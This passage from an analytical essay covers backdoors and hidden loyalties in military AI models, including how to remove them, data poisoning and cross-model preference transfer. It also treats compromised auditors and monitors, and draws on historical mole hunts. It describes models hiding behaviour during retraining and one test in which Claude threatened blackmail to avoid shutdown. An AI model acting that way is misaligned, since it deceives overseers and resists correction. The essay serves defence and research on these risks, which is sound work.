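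In eight of the 19 cases where the model still recognised the trigger, the attacker's trigger now usually set off the defender's harmful action. The researchers also found some hidden cases of this among the 56 erased backdoors. A defender therefore shouldn't put a model back into use between steps 2 and 3, and should choose an action that would do little damage if it went wrong.

Step 3 removed almost all of the surviving backdoors. Huang and colleagues report detailed results for 40 runs. In 22 of them, they taught the model to ignore the defender's trigger and continue its task, and the attacker's backdoor ended up working less than 5 percent of the time in 21. In the other 18, they taught the model to point out the defender's trigger and refuse the harmful action, and the backdoor ended up below 5 percent in 14. The 40 runs included a disproportionate share of backdoors that hadn't fully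 survived step 2, so the toughest cases may be under-represented.

No original backdoor fully survived step 2 if the defender's trigger was of the same general type, for example if both triggers were places or both were languages. The model seems to have learned one general response to a type of trigger, and the defender's training then overwrote that response. A defender could try planting one backdoor of each type, but would have to guess which types an attacker might use.

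An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once. When the researchers installed two, three or four, step 2 erased only 28 of 78, or about 36 percent. Step 3 still worked well, leaving 19 of 21 below the 5 percent mark. In another test, the researchers assumed that the defender had discovered one of the triggers and trained that backdoor away directly. This also removed the other backdoors in 52 of 60 cases. But in one of the failures, a backdoor that sent money whenever the user wrote in French still worked every time. A state that finds and removes one backdoor therefore has some reason to hope that any others are gone too, but it still has to look for them.

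How well a backdoor survived also depended on which AI model had written the examples that taught it to the agent, a detail a defender would never see. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived step 2 and taught them again with examples from a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but step 2 erased four of the five. The sample is small, but it suggests that backdoors that behave identically can differ greatly in how hard they are to remove. Attackers can also build backdoors to survive later training, and these are harder to remove.

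The repair took little computing power, with each training run using a single processor. The agent lost little of its ability to do ordinary tasks, though the original model had completed only 50 to 69 percent of them, depending on the type. The study covers one fairly small model in one simulated environment, so a larger model or a drone's vision system might respond differently.

The researchers also looked inside a repaired model with a tool that shows which words its internal activity is pushing it towards. The model behaved normally when given the old trigger, but words connected with the trigger still appeared in its middle layers. The repair had cut the link between the trigger and the harmful action without removing every trace of the trigger. The remaining traces may be harmless, but they could also make it easier for further training to restore the link than to create a new one.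 The researchers didn't test this.

### Changing the weights directly

NEEDLE did best among the weight-editing methods in the comparison by Kim and colleagues. It requires having the trigger but no further training. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer adds its results to a long list of numbers that it passes on. The researchers ran the same prompts with and without the trigger and took the difference between the average lists. This difference gives a direction in which the trigger pushes the model's activity. They then changed the weights so that the edited layers could no longer push in that direction.

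Simply removing b damaged the model's safeguards, because b overlapped with the directions that the model uses when it refuses harmful requests. NEEDLE therefore identifies four refusal directions and protects them. If u is the part of b that lies outside those four directions, the edit to a layer's output weights W is

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖².

Here bᵀW measures how far the layer can push along b, and the edit sets it to zero. The edit subtracts only multiples of u, which has no component along the refusal directions, so the layer's contribution to refusal doesn't change. Changes in earlier layers can still affect refusal later on, so NEEDLE edits the layers in order and makes a small correction after each one.

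In one test on Gemma, removing b without this protection raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE kept the rise to about 6 points. Across all six backdoors, the rate on Gemma rose by an average of 4 points, ranging from less than 1 to 9. On Qwen it fell by an average of 3.7 points, but only because removing one backdoor lowered it by 28.5 points. For the other five, it rose by an average of about 1 point. The models lost less than 1 percent of their measured ability.

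NEEDLE completely removed the backdoors that wrote a secret key into code, which the trigger-based fine-tuning had failed to remove. It did worst on backdoors that made the model refuse harmless requests, leaving the trigger working up to 15.5 percent of the time on Qwen. Because those backdoors produced a kind of refusal, NEEDLE partly preserved the behaviour it was meant to remove. Similarly, if a drone's backdoor makes it decline to fire, an edit that removes the backdoor might also weaken the drone's ability to hold fire when it sees civilians.

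A state could combine NEEDLE with a trigger finder such as the Microsoft scanner. Both tools would have to work, and an army would need a trigger finder for pictures instead of text.

### How would the defender know it had worked?

The researchers in all these studies had planted the backdoors themselves, so after each repair they could use the original trigger and count how often the harmful behaviour appeared. Even in the 115 experiments, where they made the repairs without the trigger, they used it to measure the results. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether a repair worked, because the model behaves normally on every test both before and after it.

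The defender has to rely on the success rate in other people's experiments. If there was a probability p that the model had a backdoor, and the repair removes a share e of such backdoors, the probability that one remains is

p × (1 − e).

With p at 50 percent and e at 90 percent, the remaining risk is 5 percent. If the attacker used a backdoor that is harder to remove and e is really 50 percent, the risk is 25 percent, but the defender would see no difference. Repeating the repair helps only if it sometimes removes a backdoor that it missed the first time.

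The defender can roughly estimate e by planting various backdoors in spare copies of the same model, running the repair on each copy, and counting how many of the backdoors survive. That would at least reveal a repair that doesn't work on this model at all. But the test backdoors would reflect the defender's guesses about the attacker, and the experiment with differently written examples shows that even a correct guess about the trigger and the action may not be enough.

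An army that keeps updating a repaired model also needs to know whether the bad behaviour can come back. It could copy a test from *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026). The experimenters trained two models to follow hints to wrong answers, and the models did so about 70 percent of the time. After each attempt to suppress the cheating, the experimenters trained the models further on 6,000 harmless reasoning problems and checked whether it had returned.

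### Loyalties without a trigger

A secret loyalty may be harder to remove than any of these backdoors. The defender in the 115 experiments seems to have succeeded partly by overwriting the link the model had learned between a type of trigger and a response. A model that advances a foreign government's interests whenever it judges the moment right may have no such link. NEEDLE also cannot compare prompts with and without a trigger if the model is reacting to a whole situation.

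Training can correct only the behaviour that appears in training. A capable model that recognised it was being retrained could behave loyally towards its owner until the retraining ended, leaving nothing in its answers to correct. The models in *Sleeper Agents* didn't have to reason like this, because their bad behaviour stayed hidden when the trigger was absent.

Someone who knew or guessed which government the model served could write thousands of situations in which the model might help that government, and train it to act properly in each. It is uncertain whether the model would learn to treat that government fairly in general or only to act properly in the situations it was trained on.

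Researchers also disagree about how deeply a loyalty would be embedded. Some expect that instilling one would take much more data than planting a simple backdoor. Others expect it to take little, because a large model has already learned about a government, its aims and how disloyal employees behave, so the attacker only has to connect these. Neither view establishes how hard the loyalty would be to remove. Forethought listed as an open question whether a defender can train out even a password-activated loyalty without knowing the password.

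### Repairing a fault that everyone can see

Retraining has much better prospects once investigators have identified the bad behaviour and can measure it. In 2025 Anthropic tested its Claude models in a fictional company whose executive planned to shut the model down. In some versions of the test, the model threatened to reveal the executive's affair up to 96 percent of the time. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*, Anthropic later blamed internet text that depicts AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. No attacker was involved, but the fault resembled poisoning because it came from pre-training data and survived later safety training.

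Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that showing the model examples of good behaviour helped only a little. Adding the reasons for behaving well, along with examples in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked better. The variety and quality of the training data also helped. Anthropic says the blackmail has now disappeared from its models. The company had a test that reliably produced the bad behaviour, so it could check whether each remedy worked.

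AI agents can now do some of this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced known faults, such as flattery and political bias, with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a broader trial with ten known faults, including deception and susceptibility to jailbreaks, or prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The agents in that trial proposed training methods and data, then tried to improve the model's scores on several safety tests without losing much general ability.

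The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test that the agents hadn't used during development, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents with ideas from experienced human researchers didn't improve the results. A state that had exposed a model's hidden behaviour might therefore be able to try many repairs quickly.

But public tests could already measure all ten faults. An agent can't improve a model's score on a backdoor that no test reveals. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* also says that such tests only approximate real misbehaviour, and that it didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

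### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In a few special cases, a defender can remove a backdoor without knowing the trigger or even whether a backdoor exists. Goldwasser, who helped prove that some backdoors are undetectable, later showed this with Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). Their methods rely on the correct answers having a known mathematical structure.

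Suppose a model estimates an aircraft's weight from a set of sensor readings, x. The correct answer, f(x), is each reading multiplied by a fixed number, all added together. For any other set of readings r, it is then true that

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

An attacker may have altered an input x slightly so that it triggers a backdoor. The defender picks r at random, runs the model on x + r and on r instead of on x, and subtracts the second output from the first. Adding r scrambles the alteration, so it no longer works as a trigger. If the model is wrong on 1 percent of random inputs, each result is wrong at most 2 percent of the time. The defender repeats this with many values of r and takes the median result, which is almost certainly right.

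This is a simplified version of one of the paper's methods, which corrects the answers one at a time and doesn't require access to the weights. Another method produces a complete replacement model under a different mathematical condition. Both require the defender to know that the correct answers have the required structure. Some calculations inside a weapon might have it, but recognising a truck doesn't. If you add random numbers to every point in a picture of a truck, no simple formula connects the label of the result with the label of the original. For the same reason, the method doesn't extend to chatbots.

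### Building the model again

Training from scratch discards the old weights and everything hidden in them. This works even if the defender doesn't know the trigger, as long as the new training data is clean.

Even a small amount of poisoned text could plant the backdoor again. The 250-document attack mentioned earlier comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025), which trained models of several sizes from scratch on text that included documents with a trigger followed by gibberish. The models learned to produce gibberish whenever they saw the trigger. The largest model needed about as many poisoned documents as the smallest, although it trained on more than 20 times as much text. Poisoned documents made up less than two millionths of its training text.

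Diluting the poisoned documents with more clean text therefore wouldn't help, and filtering helps less than its success rate suggests. If a filter catches a random 99 percent of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant about 25,000. Planting that many takes more work and is more likely to attract attention, but a state could manage it. The gibberish backdoor is very simple, though, and a more complicated one may need many more documents.

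Tamper-proof records of the training data, which Forethought recommends, could help more than filters. If investigators trace the poison to one supplier or one week's downloads, the company can retrain without that batch.

Even a leading developer can struggle to keep known material out of its training data. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report and a review of it by one of its Claude models, which had access to internal documents. The review pointed out that a mechanism for excluding data from training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic called the criticisms fair. No attacker was involved here either, but a model that has trained on its own tests may learn to recognise them, which would make passing them weaker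 evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

The old model can also contaminate the new one, because developers often use one model to write training examples for the next. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had a model that preferred owls generate lists of numbers, then fine-tuned another model on them. The second model's preference for owls increased, although the lists never mentioned them. The preference spread only when both models had started from the same base model.

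In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues (2026) demonstrated an attack without that limit. They told one model to love the United Kingdom, had it answer ordinary questions, and deleted every answer that openly referred to the country. Models from other families, including GPT-4.1, still became more favourable to the UK after training on the remaining answers. The effect persisted when another model rewrote every answer, and when the answers were screened by an AI judge given an exact description of the attack.

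In both experiments, a model passed on a preference, which is far less than a working plan to help a foreign power. The results still suggest that any state replacing a compromised model should throw out everything that model wrote for the training set, however innocent it looks. The state also has to account for less obvious contributions, such as scores the old model gave to other models' answers.

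The cost of retraining depends on the size of the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, put the final training run of its V3 language model at about $5.6 million in its 2024 technical report, excluding earlier research and experiments. The main stage took just under two months. The most ambitious models cost far more. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest runs had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. A developer repeating a run would avoid some of the research, but would have to check the data, pay for the computing again and repeat the safety tests.

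A drone that only has to recognise vehicles can use a much smaller model, which a developer might train from scratch in days. The harder part would be checking hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures and flying enough tests to trust the result. Many developers begin with a general vision model that somebody else trained, and if the backdoor is in that model, they have to replace it too. An army that bought its drones from a contractor may have neither the pictures nor the name of the starting model, unless it asked for them in the contract.

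## What if the investigators or the repair tools are compromised too?

An army that trains a new model from scratch still has to trust whoever chose the training data, just as a service that hunts for a spy has to trust its investigators. If any of these people work for the enemy, they can make the remedy miss the compromise. An enemy with no one in these roles may still be able to trick a state into purging loyal officers or grounding uncompromised machines.

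### Robert Hanssen and the wrong suspect

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spent most of his career there in counterintelligence against the Soviets. He also sold secrets to Moscow in three periods between 1979 and his arrest in February 2001. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) describes how his job helped him avoid detection.

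In October 1985 Hanssen gave the KGB the names of the FBI's two most important Soviet sources, both KGB officers. Ames had already named them that June. According to the *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants* (Pluta, 2001), Hanssen betrayed these two and a third man expressly to protect himself, presumably because a source inside the KGB might have learned of him and told the FBI. He also gave the KGB an FBI report on possible Soviet spies in American agencies. When the FBI began to investigate Felix Bloch, a State Department official, Hanssen told the KGB, which warned Bloch. Hanssen broke off contact with the KGB in December 1991, just as the FBI and CIA were starting a new spy hunt that he knew about.

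From 1995 he had a computer connected to the FBI's case files. He searched them for his own name, his home address, the phrase "dead drop" and the park where he exchanged signals with the Russians. In spring 1999 he came across the hunt for himself, and within a day he knew the name of the man the FBI suspected instead. The system logged all these searches, but the FBI checked such logs only after an allegation.

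The suspect was Brian Kelley, a CIA officer who had helped uncover Bloch and was therefore one of the few people who could have betrayed that investigation. CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* tells the story largely as Kelley and his lawyer remember it. The FBI gave him a polygraph test on a pretext, and he passed. Some investigators concluded that he was a spy skilled enough to beat the test. Then an FBI agent posing as a Russian came to his door and offered to get him out of the country. Kelley reported the visit the next morning, and the investigators took this as a sign that he had seen through the trick.

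Both results should have made them less suspicious. The National Research Council's figures for a sensitive polygraph imply that about 20 percent of spies pass, compared with 84 percent of loyal employees. So an investigator who was 50 percent sure of Kelley's guilt before the test should have been about 19 percent sure afterwards. About a third of the team believed him, but the CIA suspended him for a year and a half.

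The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found the initial choice of Kelley as a suspect understandable. It mainly criticized the FBI for being unable to imagine that the spy was one of its own. The FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into an FBI employee in this search, although some of the evidence pointed to the FBI.

Hanssen could read the FBI's files on the hunt for the spy, but the evidence that exposed him came from a Russian archive, where he couldn't remove it. The investigators had offered money in Moscow for evidence that would convict Kelley, and a former KGB officer sold them the KGB's file on its spy. The journalist Tim Weiner told Connecticut Public (2023) that the price was $7 million. The file included a recording of a 1986 telephone call, and somebody on the team recognised Hanssen's voice. The FBI also obtained a plastic bag that the spy had wrapped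 round a package for the KGB, and found two of Hanssen's fingerprints on the bag.

### The informer among the IRA's spy-hunters

The British Army agent known as Stakeknife took part in a hunt for traitors himself, whereas Hanssen spied on one from nearby. Stakeknife belonged to the Internal Security Unit of the Provisional IRA, the armed group that fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. The unit interrogated suspected informers, many of whom the IRA then killed. The IRA wasn't a state, but it also had to find traitors among its own enforcers.

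The Army recruited Stakeknife in the late 1970s and ran him into the 1990s, according to a list of key facts published by PSNI, Northern Ireland's police service. He met his handlers about once a week, and investigators recovered 3,517 reports attributed to him. He could tell the British whom the IRA suspected and whom his unit had abducted. He was also well placed to shift suspicion from himself to others. It is hard to establish how often he did so, partly because the Ministry of Defence destroyed original records of his meetings.

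Operation Kenova's *Final Report*, which followed a nine-year police investigation, implicates the agent in 14 murders and the abduction of 15 other people. It found that the authorities repeatedly failed to act on his warnings, apparently because they put his safety ahead of people they could have saved. Kenova concluded that running him had probably led to more deaths than it prevented.

A spy-hunter's results are poor evidence of his loyalty. A unit that catches real informers looks effective, and its members look loyal, even if one of them is an informer.

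The IRA doesn't seem to have established Freddie Scappaticci's guilt before newspapers named him as the British agent Stakeknife in 2003. He denied it until he died in 2023. The Irish prime minister named him in parliament in February 2026 (The Irish Times, *Taoiseach names Freddie Scappaticci in the Dáil as former British agent Stakeknife*, 2026). The British government had refused to let Kenova confirm the name.

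### La bleuite

An enemy can feed investigators false evidence even if it has no agents among them. France did this during the Algerian war of independence, in an operation known as *la bleuite* (roughly "the blue sickness"), after the blue overalls worn by former rebels who had joined the French in Algiers. BookBeat's *Opération Bleuite, infiltration et d'intoxication pendant la Guerre d'Algérie*, a bookseller's summary, credits the operation to France's foreign intelligence service, but the usual account gives the main role to an army captain, Paul-Alain Léger.

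In the best-known episode, Léger arrested a young supporter of the National Liberation Front (FLN). He let her see papers suggesting that rebel officers in the mountains of Kabylia were working for France, then released her. She went to the rebels, who tortured her, and she told them what she had seen. In 1958 the regional commander, Colonel Amirouche, began arresting people he suspected. His interrogators tortured them for the names of accomplices, and he wrote to other commanders to warn them of the plot. Educated recruits from the cities were especially at risk.

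The number of deaths is disputed. A count attributed to the FLN's own records gives just under 500 executions in Kabylia. Other estimates are in the thousands, and some include regions where later purges had separate causes.

It is also unclear how much of the killing France caused. Ageron (1998), in *Complots et purges dans l'armée de libération algérienne (1958-1961)*, blames spy mania, fear of betrayal and sectarianism within the rebel army, and says that the purges often decimated its officers and demoralised its men. The French papers probably worked because Amirouche already expected treachery. After that, the torture produced new suspects without further French effort. Some Iranian officials suspect that Israeli agents are using a similar trick by denouncing the officials' loyal colleagues.

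A more famous story of this kind is probably untrue. Several memoirs claim that Nazi Germany's security service forged a dossier showing Marshal Tukhachevsky conspiring with German generals, and that it reached Stalin in 1937. In one version, it went through the president of Czechoslovakia. Historians doubt that the dossier mattered, if it existed. The prosecution relied on forced confessions, and researchers have not found the dossier in the Soviet archives. After the war, German officials also had a motive to claim credit for destroying the Red Army's command.

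### Angleton and the defector he believed

A mole hunt can go badly wrong even if the enemy didn't plan for it to. Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer, defected to the CIA in December 1961. He said the KGB had an agent connected with the CIA whose code name was Sasha, who had served in Germany, and whose real name probably began with K. He also predicted that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him.

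James Angleton, the CIA's counterintelligence chief, believed Golitsyn and let him study files on the agency's own officers. The investigators began with people who matched Golitsyn's description. Peter Karlow lost his career in 1963 because he had served in Germany and his name began with K. Published counts of the officers who came under suspicion range from about 40 to more than 100, depending partly on what counts as suspicion. The hunt found no Soviet agent among the CIA's staff officers. Golitsyn's clue may have referred to a former contract agent in Germany who had once used a surname beginning with K.

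Golitsyn had warned of false defectors, so anyone who contradicted him seemed to confirm his warning. When another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected in 1964, the CIA held him for more than three years, much of it in solitary confinement. It later accepted him as genuine, though a few former officers never did. The agency also distrusted other Soviet volunteers, and historians disagree about how close its recruitment in the Soviet Union came to stopping.

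Clare Edward Petty, a member of Angleton's staff, eventually reviewed the damage and concluded that the most likely Soviet agent was Angleton himself. There is no good evidence for this, or for the idea that the KGB sent Golitsyn to cause the hunt. But Petty's suspicion shows how hard it is to tell from the harm an investigator does whether he is incompetent or treacherous.

In 1980 Congress passed a law that allowed the CIA to compensate officers wronged in the hunt. Karlow and at least two others received money, but they had lost years in which they could have been running operations.

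### A compiler that restores its own backdoor

The classic machine equivalent of a corrupt investigator is a compiler, the program that translates source code, which people can read, into machine code, which a computer runs. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It works like this:

1. The attacker adds two hidden instructions to the compiler's source code. The first makes the compiler insert a backdoor whenever it translates the program that checks passwords. The second makes it insert both instructions whenever it translates a compiler.
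2. The attacker translates this source code with a clean compiler, which produces a compromised one.
3. The attacker deletes the two instructions from the source code, which is now clean.
4. The owner grows suspicious, reads the source code and finds nothing wrong. To be safe, the owner builds a new compiler from it, but has to use the old compiler to do so. The old compiler adds the two instructions to the new one.

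The owner can repeat the fourth step any number of times and the backdoor will remain. Inspecting the password program's source code doesn't help either, because the backdoor is only in the machine code. The SolarWinds hackers used a simpler form of the same idea when they altered updates as they were being built, though their program didn't reproduce itself in new build tools.

In 2005, the computer scientist David Wheeler published a way to check a suspect compiler using a second compiler with a different origin. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code and T the second compiler. C(s, X) is the program that compiler X produces from s.

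1. The inspector uses T to build a new version of the suspect compiler, B = C(s, T).
2. The inspector uses B to build it again, B′ = C(s, B).
3. The inspector compares B′ with A, bit by bit.

The files A and B usually differ because T and A translate code differently. But if A has not been tampered with, both are translations of the same source code, so they produce the same output from the same input, and B′ should match A exactly. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, it has extra instructions that B′ lacks, and the files differ.

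The second compiler can be slow, or even contain a different backdoor, as long as it doesn't tamper with this translation in the same way as A. Wheeler used the method on real compilers and later formally proved that it works under stated conditions, one of which is that a compiler always produces exactly the same output from the same input. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to check that code for malicious instructions.

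### When models check and train other models

Developers use AI models to filter training data, label examples, grade other models' answers and look for faults. A compromised model in any of these jobs could act like Thompson's compiler. If the drone model that ignores marked trucks labels the pictures for its replacement, the new model learns to ignore those trucks too. If the new model then labels the data for the next one, the backdoor can survive every rebuild.

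Researchers have passed a preference from one model to another, but a backdoor that restores itself over many generations of models is still hypothetical. It might also fade, whereas a compromised compiler copies its backdoor exactly. If each generation of models had an 80 percent chance of passing the backdoor on, it would survive five generations only about a third of the time.

Wheeler's comparison doesn't carry over directly to trained models. Two untampered training runs usually produce different weights, because they start from different random numbers and present the examples in a different order, so a mismatch between the files wouldn't be evidence of tampering. The owner could instead have two unrelated models label the same pictures, and have people check the ones where the models disagree. This would expose the marked trucks unless both models had learned to ignore them.

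If two auditors each miss 20 percent of backdoors and their errors are independent, together they miss only 4 percent. If the second auditor is a copy of the first, it misses the same backdoors, so together they still miss 20 percent.

An independent auditor therefore shouldn't share the following with the model it audits:

- A starting model. Two companies may both have built on the same openly available model, so different brand names prove little.
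- Training data, including labels, examples or scores from the audited model or from a common third model. Otherwise the same poison could have reached both.
- Staff, computers or passwords that would let one person alter both models.
- A private channel. The auditor needs to see the other model's answers, and preferably its weights, but the audited model shouldn't be able to send the auditor instructions hidden in those answers.

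The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a language model may treat part of the text it reads as an instruction. An attacker can also poison the models that monitor other models, so adding another monitor helps only if it is independent. To get an independent auditor, a state may have to accept a less capable one and use people to check what that auditor can't.

### Could a false alarm ground a fleet?

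If an enemy could provoke a purge in Algeria with a few forged papers, an enemy might also get a drone fleet grounded by claiming to have put a backdoor in it. This is an inference, not a description of a known attack.

The enemy would have to make the claim credible, perhaps by publishing part of the stolen weights file along with footage of a drone flying past a truck with an odd marking. The theft proves only that the enemy has read the file, and the drone might have missed the truck through an ordinary error. But the army has no quick way to prove that the model is clean.

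If p is the probability that the claim is true, D the damage a real backdoor would do, and G the cost of grounding the fleet, it makes sense to ground the fleet when

p × D > G.

If a backdoor would do 20 times as much damage as a grounding, the enemy can provoke a grounding by convincing the army that the chance of a backdoor is more than 5 percent. A careful army is therefore easier to fool than a reckless one. The enemy can also publish its claim on the morning of an attack, when a grounding would do much more damage than the army assumed in its plans.

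| | False alarm about a drone fleet | Provoked purge |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | One order could ground every drone within hours | Arrests spread over weeks or months |
| Damage | The whole fleet is out of use at once, but intact | Fewer people are lost at first, but many may die, and the survivors stop trusting each other |
| Recovery | Hours or days if the army has a version it trusts, longer if it doesn't | Years, and never for those who were killed |

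Grounding the drones doesn't harm them, but an enemy that attacks while they are grounded may take territory the army can't win back. A grounding could therefore do more lasting harm than a peacetime purge, even though it is much easier to reverse.

The enemy can also make false claims of compromise repeatedly. If an army grounds its drones after every claim, it will often be without them, but if it learns to ignore such claims, it may ignore a true one. Deciding in advance what evidence justifies a grounding would help. Running part of the fleet on a model with a separate origin would also help, as long as the claim concerned only one of the models.

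### The people who hold the keys

To restore a fleet of drones, someone has to decide which stored version of the software is clean and sign it with a secret key so that the drones will accept it. An enemy who recruits that person can get a compromised version signed, and it would pass as the clean one. A state that replaces thousands of soldiers with machines has fewer people to suspect, but each of them could do far more harm than a soldier.

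Stolen keys can be just as useful to attackers. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a Microsoft signing key to forge the digital passes that let people into their email, and read the messages of senior American officials. A government review the following year found that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

An attacker can also earn trust in order to abuse it. A programmer using the name Jia Tan helped maintain XZ Utils, a free compression tool used in many Linux systems, for more than two years and gained the authority to publish new versions. Two versions released in early 2024 contained a backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it because logins on his test machine took about half a second longer than usual. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

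The usual protection is to divide authority among several people. ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, does this with the master key that helps authenticate them. It uses the key in recorded ceremonies with several key holders present. The table shows the trade-off for a state with five key holders, each with an independent 5 percent chance of working for the enemy.

| Signatures needed | Enemy can approve a poisoned version | Enemy can block a clean version |
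|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 23% | Less than 1 in 3 million |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All five | Less than 1 in 3 million | 23% |

Requiring three signatures looks by far the best, but the figures depend on the five holders being independent. If they all work in the same office, one recruiter may win over several of them, or a superior might order them all to sign. They may also all approve a version on the same technician's word that it is clean, in which case the enemy has to compromise only the technician.

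A state can watch five people far more closely than 10,000, and it can choose them from different services and rotate them. But it still has to rely on vetting, surveillance and tip-offs, with the same risk of accusing someone innocent, like Kelley. If a ruler arrests three of the five on a false denunciation before anyone replaces their keys, the other two can't approve a clean version, and the fleet stays on the ground.
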